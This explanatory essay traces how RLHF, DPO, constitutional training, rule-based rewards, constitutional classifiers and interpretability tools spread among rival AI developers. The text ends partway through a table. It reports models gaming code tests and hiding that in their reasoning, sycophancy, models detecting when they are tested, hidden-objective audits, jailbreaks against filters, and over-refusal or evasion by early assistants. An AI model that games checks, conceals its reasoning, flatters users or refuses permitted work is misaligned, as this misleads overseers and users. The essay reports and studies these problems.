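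People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased. It also followed harmful requests, and when asked to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3.

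The first versions did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, an example of a safety tax. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of that loss by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training. They considered this important because developers might not adopt a technique that made their models much less capable.

### How rivals came to use it

Anthropic described its own version of training on human feedback in April 2022, one month after the InstructGPT paper. Such a system takes more than a month to build, so the company must have started earlier. It didn't much need OpenAI's publications, because Amodei and Brown had worked on the method at OpenAI before they co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, who worked on InstructGPT, had also moved to Anthropic by the time its paper came out.

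Anthropic's researchers trained an assistant on conversations in which people asked for help and chose the better of two replies at each turn, and on others in which people tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. They found that the training lowered small models' scores on standard tests but slightly raised large models' scores. A frontier developer therefore had less reason to worry that safety training would weaken its models than InstructGPT's early results suggested.

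In December 2021, Anthropic researchers proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues adopted those terms and credited Anthropic. DeepMind's researchers also adopted them, but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly.

DeepMind's version was Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, published in September 2022. They thought asking people whether a reply was harmful was too vague, so they wrote 23 specific rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Participants got one rule at a time, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model to predict rule-breaking and others to predict which replies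 people preferred, whereas Anthropic had trained a single reward model on all its feedback.

People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. When it cited evidence for a factual answer, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time. Glaese and colleagues also found that the training could worsen some biases against social groups, since judging one conversation at a time does not reveal a pattern across many. With Sparrow, DeepMind improved on a rival's method, because asking about specific rules produced more useful data for the same effort. Sparrow too involved a former OpenAI employee, Geoffrey Irving, a senior author who had worked on the 2019 GPT-2 experiments. Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he helped lead the InstructGPT team.

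Glaese and colleagues noted that two other chatbots of 2022, Google's LaMDA (built outside DeepMind) and Meta's BlenderBot 3, used no reinforcement learning. LaMDA's developers collected judgements on individual safety rules, but used them to filter and rank replies. So in the summer of 2022, two large companies had access to OpenAI's papers but had chosen other methods.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, on 30 November 2022. By one estimate, the chatbot had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. People still disagree about how much of that success came from RLHF. Under Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter credited RLHF with most of it. Christiano thought that the free, simple chat interface mattered more, and that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. The commenter later pointed to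 Microsoft's February 2023 Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users and seemed to have been trained without RLHF, though that was a guess because the training process was private.

Several rival developers reported using RLHF in 2023. Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, listed it among the methods behind its ChatGLM-6B model in March. In July, Meta described in detail how it had trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, on more than a million human comparisons. Like DeepMind, Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Alibaba described RLHF in its September report on its Qwen models, and Google described it in its first Gemini report in December.

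| Developer | First public document showing RLHF on a language model | Status of the model | Months since OpenAI's GPT-2 paper (September 2019) | Months since the InstructGPT paper (March 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2022 | Research only | 31 | 1 |
| DeepMind | September 2022 | Research only | 36 | 6 |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu) | March 2023 | Released | 42 | 12 |
| Meta | July 2023 | Released | 46 | 16 |
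| Alibaba | September 2023 | Released | 48 | 18 |
| Google DeepMind | December 2023 | Released | 51 | 21 |

The two companies that published before ChatGPT both employed people who had worked on the method at OpenAI, and DeepMind had helped to invent it. Companies without that history published later, and four documents describing released models appeared within 13 months of ChatGPT. For about three years, then, RLHF for language models spread mainly through people who knew how to do it. After that it spread because it made a product that customers wanted, so its spread is weak evidence that competition would also spread a safety method that doesn't attract customers.

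### Cheaper versions and other sources of reward

RLHF is awkward to run because a developer has to train and store several large networks at once, and the reinforcement learning can be unstable. In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

It follows from the two formulas above. If a language model trains perfectly on the adjusted reward, its final probability of giving an answer is proportional to ρ × e^(*r*/β). That can be rearranged to find the reward from the probabilities:

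*r* = β × log(π / ρ) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, and the preference formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model. For example, suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The formula gives 2 / (2 + 0.5), an 80% predicted chance that people will prefer A. If they did prefer A, DPO adjusts the language model to raise that prediction.

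Mistral used DPO for a released model in December 2023, seven months after the DPO paper, and DeepSeek did so a month later. Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 over the usual reinforcement learning algorithm because, according to its July 2024 report, DPO needed less computing and worked better in its tests. These lags are shorter than most of those for RLHF, which makes sense because a small team can copy DPO from a published formula. DPO came from a university, which supports the argument that more independent searchers find more methods, but not the argument that they need to be commercial rivals.

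Other researchers have loosened the requirements further. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes two examples. IPO drops DPO's assumption about how rewards produce preferences, and KTO needs only a judgement of whether a single answer is good or bad. Like DPO, both replace RLHF's training method but still learn from judgements about answers.

The bigger change since 2022 has been in the source of the reward. Anthropic introduced constitutional training, in which an AI judge provides the reward. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. OpenAI released a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning in September 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning on such checks could teach a model to reason through long problems. DeepSeek still used preference-based reward models for general requests, where no program can check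 the answer. By 2026 developers commonly combined rewards from human comparisons, AI judgements and automatic checks.

### The flaws that spread with it

Language models trained on human feedback had the same problem as the Pong agent. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately trained some models too far against a fixed reward model. As the predicted reward rose, people liked the summaries more at first, then less. The penalty for drifting from the original model slows this decline, but developers have to guess how strong to make it.

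Models learn flattery from the people who judge their answers. If those people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the language model learns to agree. In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and other researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found flattery in all five. In data from human comparisons, they also found that agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose.

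This weakens one benefit of having several developers, because companies that train on the same kind of human judgement tend to make the same mistakes. A customer who noticed flattery in one assistant could not have avoided it by switching to another.

It can also get worse without the developer noticing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had started to praise users' bad ideas. OpenAI said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that held flattery in check. Users' approval was a poor guide to what was good for them, just as the evaluators' approval had been a poor guide to what the robot hand was doing.

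Another difficulty is whose approval counts. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia. They agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and a reward model turns such disagreements into a single score. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had fitted the model to the preferences of those contractors and of the researchers who wrote their instructions, not to human values in general.

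Training with automatic checks, such as code tests, doesn't reward flattery because the checks have no opinions to agree with, but models can exploit them too. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model in training had learned to make programming tests pass without solving the problems, and had often written out its plan to do so in its reasoning. When they penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model kept cheating but mostly stopped mentioning it.

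## Who first trained models on written principles, and what did rivals do with the idea?

RLHF stores a developer's standards in tens of thousands of human judgements, which nobody can read through and which companies often keep private. In 2022 two developers wrote their standards down. DeepMind gave a list of rules to the people who rated its chatbot Sparrow. Three months later Anthropic gave a list of principles to an AI and had it do much of the rating, a method the company called Constitutional AI.

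### Sparrow's rules

Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for the chatbot Sparrow before they knew how it would break them. They based the rules on likely harms described in published research, and asked an in-house legal expert about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice. They kept each rule short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others. Then they looked for conversations in which the chatbot failed. People still made all the judgements that the system learned from, using the written rules as a guide to what to look for.

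### One prompt through Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier RLHF assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. Once someone had made an objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation, because its raters had rewarded evasion. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would turn down harmful requests and explain why, and a way to change its behaviour without collecting new human ratings each time.

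They started with a model that they had trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it would go along with most requests. One prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. In the rewriting stage:

1. The model answered the prompt by recommending an app for the job (a made-up one).
2. The researchers told it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
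3. They told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advised against the hack and warned of legal trouble.
4. They ran four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.
5. They trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers to about 183,000 such prompts, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Each rewritten answer came straight after the original request, so the model learned to give the better answer at once.

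In the comparison stage:

1. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt.
2. The researchers showed both answers to a judge, which was another language model, along with a principle from a second list of 16. One principle was to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. They recorded the probability that the judge gave to each choice.
3. They trained a reward model on the judge's choices about harm and on people's choices about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning exactly as in RLHF.

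If the judge gives one of the wifi answers an 80% chance of being better, RLHF's preference formula trains the reward model to score that answer about 1.39 points higher, because e^1.39 is about 4 and 4 / (4 + 1) is 0.8. Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge reason step by step before choosing. This made the judge almost certain of its choices, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. They fixed this by limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target score difference at about 0.41.

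### What Anthropic found

Paid workers chatted with pairs of models and picked the better reply, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Models trained with the AI judge were significantly more harmless than models trained on human feedback, lost little helpfulness, and were almost never evasive. In Anthropic's earlier work, making an assistant more harmless had usually made it less helpful, so the method seemed to reduce this trade-off.

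The design of the comparison favoured the new method, though. Bai and colleagues told the workers to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one if both were harmless. The model trained on human ratings had learned from older ratings by people who had no such instruction and had probably rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the better standard, not from replacing human judges with an AI. Even so, Anthropic could change the AI judge's standard by editing a few sentences, whereas changing the standard behind the human ratings would have required collecting new ones.

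The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate, and for large models, skipping them and going straight to the rewrite made no noticeable difference. Adding principles did not raise harmlessness scores, but it made the rewritten answers more varied. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock reassurances, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

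Bai and colleagues noted that Sparrow, which also divided harm into separate rules, partly resembled their constitutional approach, and conceded that DeepMind had designed its rules more carefully. They also described earlier research on models that criticise themselves, including a 2022 OpenAI paper, as very similar to their rewriting stage. Anthropic's contribution was to combine these ideas and replace human judgements of harm entirely. Anthropic published only three months after DeepMind, so it had probably started its work before it could read about Sparrow.

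Anthropic did borrow from DeepMind soon afterwards, when it published Claude's first constitution in May 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude*, 2026). The constitution included principles adapted from Sparrow's rules and credited to DeepMind, alongside others based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

### Google compares the judges

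In September 2023, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind published the first direct comparison of AI and human feedback, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023). They credited Anthropic with the first attempt to train a model with AI feedback, but pointed out that it had not isolated the effect of replacing human judges with an AI. They kept the AI judge but dropped the rewriting stage and the constitution. They either simply asked the judge which answer was better or gave it detailed instructions like those human raters get.

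Google researchers trained small versions of PaLM 2, the company's language model at the time, and used the largest version to judge pairs of answers. Because language models can favour an answer for its position, the researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human evaluators then compared the trained models with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning.

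| Measure | Baseline | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often people preferred the model to the baseline | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: how often people preferred the model to the baseline | – | 64% | 63% |
| Share of replies that people rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on summaries and helpful conversation were not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI judgements cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The 88% harmlessness rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can score well on harmlessness by refusing to say anything useful.

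Lee and colleagues relied on data their rivals had published, taking summary comparisons from OpenAI and conversations from Anthropic. Their work was a research result on small models, so it counts as "study" rather than "use" on the five-level scale.

### OpenAI writes narrower rules

OpenAI was using a similar idea in a released model before Google's study came out. Its GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, described AI graders that scored the model's answers against a written rubric during training. The report came out only three months after Anthropic's paper, and OpenAI had by then spent about six months on GPT-4's safety, so the two companies may well have arrived at AI graders independently.

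In November 2024, Mu, Helyar and colleagues gave a full account of OpenAI's approach in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They credited both Anthropic's Constitutional AI and DeepMind's Sparrow. But they objected that Anthropic's principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer, left too much to the AI's discretion, and that DeepMind had needed people to annotate more than 14,000 conversations. OpenAI combined DeepMind's narrow rules with Anthropic's AI judge, and its researchers labelled only 518 answers to tune the system.

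The method breaks a policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". An AI grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and software adds those probabilities to the ordinary reward:

total reward = helpfulness score + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a probability from the grader, and each *w* is a weight that the researchers fitted to examples of good and bad answers. For example, suppose the reward model for helpfulness gives 1.2 to instructions for hacking the neighbour's wifi and 0.5 to any refusal, while the rules add 2 points for refusing and subtract 1 for judgmental language. A polite refusal that the grader thinks is 95% likely to be a refusal and 10% likely to be judgmental scores 0.5 + 1.9 − 0.1 = 2.3. A refusal with a lecture, equally likely to be a refusal but 90% likely to be judgmental, scores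 1.5. The hacking instructions stay at 1.2.

The two companies also wanted different behaviour. When users asked for criminal advice, Mu and colleagues wanted the model to apologise briefly and say it couldn't help. Anthropic's rewritten wifi answer told the user that hacking is an invasion of privacy, and might have lost points under that standard for being judgmental.

A model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained with human feedback. But a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so much of the advantage came from avoiding the excessive caution that models learned from human ratings. The method also depends on a strong grader. OpenAI's largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and its smallest only 44%, so developers without a capable model could not use the technique.

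### OpenAI teaches the model the policy

In May 2024, a year after Anthropic published Claude's constitution, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. Its core is a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from businesses that build on its models, and from users. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because users cannot override hard safety rules, but it should usually agree to insult a user who asks for a roast, because the policy against abuse is only a default. OpenAI attributed the contents to its own safety and policy work and to public feedback, so the timing and similar purpose are weak evidence that it copied Anthropic.

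OpenAI's next method was closer to Constitutional AI. *Deliberative alignment*, published in December 2024, describes training for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. OpenAI gave a model the relevant safety policy and had it reason its way to an answer. The company then removed the policy from these examples and trained the model on the reasoning and the answer. Next, it used reinforcement learning, with an AI judge that could see the policy. The trained model can recall the rules and apply them to a new request. In one example, it decoded a request written in a simple cipher, recognised that the user wanted help evading the police, and refused.

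OpenAI cited Anthropic's Constitutional AI as an earlier approach but claimed to be the first to teach a model the text of its safety rules directly. It said Anthropic's method uses the written rules only to help produce training labels. The two methods are more alike than that suggests, because Anthropic's rewriting stage also showed a model a principle, removed it and trained on the result. OpenAI's main addition was to train on reasoning that quoted the rules, so the model also learned the rules themselves.

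This method reached customers immediately. OpenAI (2024) reported in the system card for its o1 models that they reasoned about its safety policies through deliberative alignment. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted attempts to get around its safeguards better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without refusing harmless requests more often. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz thought the results were good for everyday safety, but noted that the tests used attacks designed for models that didn't reason this way. He worried more that a model judging its own outputs could entrench any mistake in its original goals. He argued that the technique helps a model already inclined to follow the rules do so more accurately, but can't make up for bad aims or a badly written rule.

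People carried these ideas between companies, as they had with RLHF. Mia Glaese, listed last on OpenAI's paper, was the first author on DeepMind's Sparrow paper, which lists her as Amelia Glaese.

### DeepSeek borrows the name

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, the same month as OpenAI's announcement. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using "the constitutional AI approach" for general requests whose answers no program can check, and cites Anthropic. V3 judged its own answers, and the researchers combined several of its votes into one verdict. Combining six votes raised V3's accuracy on a standard test of AI judges from 87.0% to 89.6%, slightly above the 88.7% of Anthropic's best model in the comparison.

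DeepSeek clearly adopted an AI judge, but its report is much weaker evidence that it adopted written safety principles. DeepSeek described its method without listing any principles, though it mentioned "additional constitutional inputs" as a way to steer the model. The benefit it reported was better performance on subjective evaluations, which measure general quality.

| Paper | Months after *Constitutional AI* | Kept from Anthropic's method | Changed |
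|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (Google) | 9 | AI choices train the reward model | No rewriting and no constitution |
| Mu and colleagues (OpenAI) | 23 | An AI applies written standards | Narrow yes-or-no rules, added directly to the reward |
| OpenAI, on deliberative alignment | 24 | AI-generated training data and an AI judge | The model learns the policy and reasons about it |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 24 | An AI judge and the name | The model votes on its own answers, with no principles listed |

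All four papers cite Anthropic, so the evidence that the idea spread between rivals is stronger than for most safety methods. The AI judge, which is cheap and improves many kinds of answers, spread furthest. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers later used AI judges to test models and to score answers against rubrics in subjects where no program can check the result.

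### Two kinds of constitution in 2026

Anthropic also came to teach its models the text of their principles. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long account of its own values (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Anthropic could have borrowed the idea from OpenAI, which had described teaching its models the text of its policies about a year earlier, or it could have developed the idea from its own earlier work.

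Anthropic published the full text of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) on 21 January 2026. It lists several Claude models among its contributors. At more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it is much longer than the lists of 16 principles in the 2022 experiments. SiliconANGLE reported that Claude had struggled to apply the older instructions to situations they didn't cover. The new constitution explains the reasoning behind Anthropic's values so that Claude can work out what to do.

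Anthropic's new constitution for Claude contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that Anthropic used the text to generate training examples and rank answers. Anthropic released the constitution under a licence that lets anyone, including competitors, reuse it without permission. Anthropic applies it to Claude models for general use, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

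OpenAI has kept more of its guidance in explicit rules. It accepts that rules can't cover everything, but argues that even a very intelligent model can't work out the right trade-off between competing values by intelligence alone. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide those trade-offs itself and people would have no text to debate. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, which its models should not pursue on their own initiative. It wrote the Model Spec mainly for people to read.

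Written principles make differences between developers easy to see. DeepMind's 2022 rules barred Sparrow from claiming feelings or opinions, but Anthropic's constitution leaves open whether Claude might have some kind of consciousness, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*.

A written standard also gives outsiders something to test a model against. In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Model Spec as possible and reported that its newer models complied more often. It acknowledged that a small part of the improvement came from judging old models by recent rules. OpenAI aims to keep the document up to three months ahead of what its models do. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August clarified how models should relate to teenagers, changed the guidance on questions with false premises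 and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

### Filters built from a constitution

A model trained on good principles can still give a dangerous answer if someone finds the right way to ask. Anthropic's researchers therefore used a written constitution to build separate filters, which they presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). The constitution lists kinds of content to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and kinds to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model writes many examples of each kind, which the researchers use to train classifiers, models that sort text into categories. One classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the main model writes it. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

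Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get past an early version. None found one technique that got answers to most of the forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. A later version raised the refusal rate for customers' ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Because the 3,000 hours of testing were on the early version, they don't show how well the later one would have held up.

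The extra computing is a clear example of a safety tax, and Anthropic worked to reduce it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) described a system that screened everything with classifiers that needed little computing and sent only suspicious conversations to classifiers that needed more. The system also used probes, small detectors that read the main model's internal computations. It took about a fortieth as much computing as a simpler design that checked every conversation in full, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Government testers from Britain and the United States tried to break various versions of it. Jan Leike, who had worked on RLHF at DeepMind and OpenAI, was by then advising the project at Anthropic.

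Filters were not new. OpenAI already had a model that detected unsafe content, and Mu and colleagues used a similar one to find training prompts. In April 2025, three months after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI adopted a filter that worked from written safety specifications. It released its o3 and o4-mini models with this filter, a reasoning model that monitored for biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged about 98.7% of the risky conversations its human testers had produced. Anthropic first released a model with its classifiers a month later, in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards in its scaling policy.

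In August 2025 xAI reported that it had put filters for biological and chemical weapons on Grok 4, seven months after Anthropic's paper. All these filters run on the developer's own computers, so they can't protect an open-weight model that someone has downloaded.

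## Who built the tools for looking inside models, and who uses them?

RLHF and constitutional training both judge a model by what it writes. But a model can write acceptable answers for the wrong reasons, such as clues in the prompt that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Interpretability researchers therefore study the computations behind the answers. For each token, every layer of a language model passes the next layer a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers mainly use two tools, probes and sparse autoencoders, to work out what those numbers represent.

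### How the two tools work

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations, such as whether a user wants help with a crime. To build one, researchers run the model on prompts they have labelled harmful or harmless and record the activations. They then choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum comes out high for the harmful prompts:

chance that the prompt is harmful = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

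Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. If *x* is (2, −1, 0.5), *w* is (1, 0.5, 2) and *b* is −1, the sum is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a chance of 82%. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced these linear probes in 2016. Running them takes little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway, but researchers can only build a probe for a property they already know to look for.

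A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. The standard version has an encoding step, a decoding step and a score that training tries to make as small as possible:

*f* = ReLU(*E* *x* + *a*)

*x*′ = *D* *f* + *c*

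loss = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, *a* and *c* are lists of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first part of the loss penalizes a poor reconstruction *x*′, and the second penalizes using many features at once.

Suppose a model has two activations but has to represent three concepts: French, computer code and cooking. It could give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The autoencoder could use those directions in both *E* and *D*, with *a* and *c* at zero. If the activations are (3, 0), the encoder computes 3 for French and −1.5 for each of the others, and ReLU leaves (3, 0, 0). The autoencoder has turned two unlabelled numbers into "French, strength 3" and can reconstruct the original activations exactly.

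If French and code are both present at strength 3, the activations are (1.5, 2.61). The encoder finds both concepts but at only half their strength, so the method depends on few concepts being present at once. During training, the penalty also pushes the autoencoder to understate every feature. With λ at 1, the correct answer of 3 for French has a loss of 0 + 3 = 3, while 2.5 has a lower loss of 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75.

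### Circuits and the two papers of 2023

Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published their introduction to circuits in March 2020. They studied a network that recognises objects in photographs and argued that people could work out how its parts combine by reading the weights between them. A neuron that detected cars, for instance, drew on one that detected windows in the upper part of an image and another that detected wheels in the lower part. But some neurons responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

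Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and continued the work there. In December 2021 his team published a mathematical account of circuits in small language models. Neel Nanda, a co-author, later led Google DeepMind's team in the same field. In September 2022 Anthropic's researchers proposed an explanation for the mixed-up neurons, which was that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if few features are active at once, as in the example of three concepts in two numbers. This made sparse autoencoders, which built on much older research into sparse coding, a natural tool to try.

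Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, a start-up, posted early results with sparse autoencoders in December 2022. On 15 September 2023 Sharkey, Hoagy Cunningham and three others, none of them at a frontier developer, published a paper on features they had extracted from small open-weight language models. On 4 October Anthropic published a paper on more than 4,000 features it had extracted from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

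The two papers came out 19 days apart, so the groups almost certainly made the discovery independently, although both drew on Anthropic's 2022 explanation. Cunningham later joined Anthropic and was the first author of *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

### Rivals improve the method

In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said the format was "inspired by the Anthropic team's excellent monthly updates" and listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. This credit is better evidence of influence between rivals than similar publication dates would be, though it doesn't show that the team chose the goal because of Anthropic.

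DeepMind and OpenAI then fixed the same flaw in different ways. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at DeepMind used separate calculations to decide whether a feature is present and how strong it is (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*). They applied the penalty only to the first calculation, so it no longer weakened the remaining features. In June, OpenAI researchers dropped the penalty and kept only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. In July, DeepMind introduced a version that sets a feature to zero unless it passes a threshold learned for that feature.

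The companies also tried the method on much larger models. In May 2024 Anthropic reported extracting up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge. In June OpenAI reported extracting 16 million features from GPT-4. To measure how much the autoencoder lost, OpenAI's researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model then performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

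At the end of July 2024, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight models. Building it took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model. Few universities could have afforded that much computing. In December 2025, DeepMind released the largest open set of such tools so far, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

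DeepMind published its first sparse autoencoder paper six months after Anthropic did, and OpenAI published one eight months after Anthropic. These research papers show that rivals studied the method, but not that they relied on it to make a product safer. Staff also kept moving between the companies. Jeff Wu, the last author of OpenAI's paper, was at Anthropic by January 2025. That month, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire (a start-up that sells interpretability tools) and several universities published a joint paper (Chughtai, Batson and colleagues, 2025).

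### DeepMind tests its own investment

In March 2025 DeepMind's team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes on a safety task, detecting harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had put a lot of work into the method but had no list of a model's true features to check it against. They chose this task because they reasoned that a valuable tool should help with some job that people could describe without mentioning interpretability.

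They took harmful and harmless prompts from public collections and disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and kept 1,014 similar ones for checking. Another 3,850 examples came from different collections and included jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were not in the training data.

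The team expected an ordinary probe to do well on familiar prompts but to pick up accidental patterns that would fail on new ones. A detector that used only a few meaningful features seemed more likely to generalise. The opposite happened:

- The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. This score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.
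- The best single feature could not separate even the training prompts properly. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.
- A detector using about 20 features matched the probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones.

The team also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. That lowered the score by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so the autoencoder had discarded information the probe needed.

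Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks showed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for questions. Smith and colleagues fixed the data before the comparison. This helped the ordinary probe and, they admitted, made the test slightly unfair to the autoencoders. They also noted that simpler methods can find such flaws.

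*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also found that ordinary probes did better on average than sparse autoencoders across many datasets. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results misled the researchers until they compared them against a stronger method and the gains vanished. Anthropic's researchers, however, had found that sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

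DeepMind's team lowered the priority of research on improving sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had put too much effort into them. It kept using them to explore strange behaviour and debug data, and did not rule out returning to the research.

### Why a negative result is a contribution

If a company finds that a method doesn't work and keeps the result private, it saves only its own money. If it publishes the result, its rivals can save money too, and they gain a test for judging the next version. Arrow advised dropping unpromising projects early, but rivals can do this only if they can see each other's failures. Companies have little commercial reason to publish those failures, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted that surprisingly few negative results existed for sparse autoencoders.

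DeepMind's result was also credible because its researchers had built Gemma Scope and would have looked better if the tool had performed best. They showed that a probe using almost no compute could detect harmful intent nearly perfectly, even behind unfamiliar jailbreaks, and recommended such probes for monitoring frontier models.

The test didn't settle how to search for an unknown fault. A probe needs labelled examples of the fault, which an auditor in that position doesn't have. Anthropic studied this harder task in the same month by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The exercise doesn't isolate the value of sparse autoencoders, because the successful teams could also search the training data. But it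 helps to explain why Anthropic kept using autoencoders while DeepMind turned to probes.

### From research to routine use

The three leading developers each published research on sparse autoencoders well before the earliest public evidence cited below that they relied on interpretability in working systems or safety checks.

| Developer | First sparse autoencoder paper | Later evidence of practical use |
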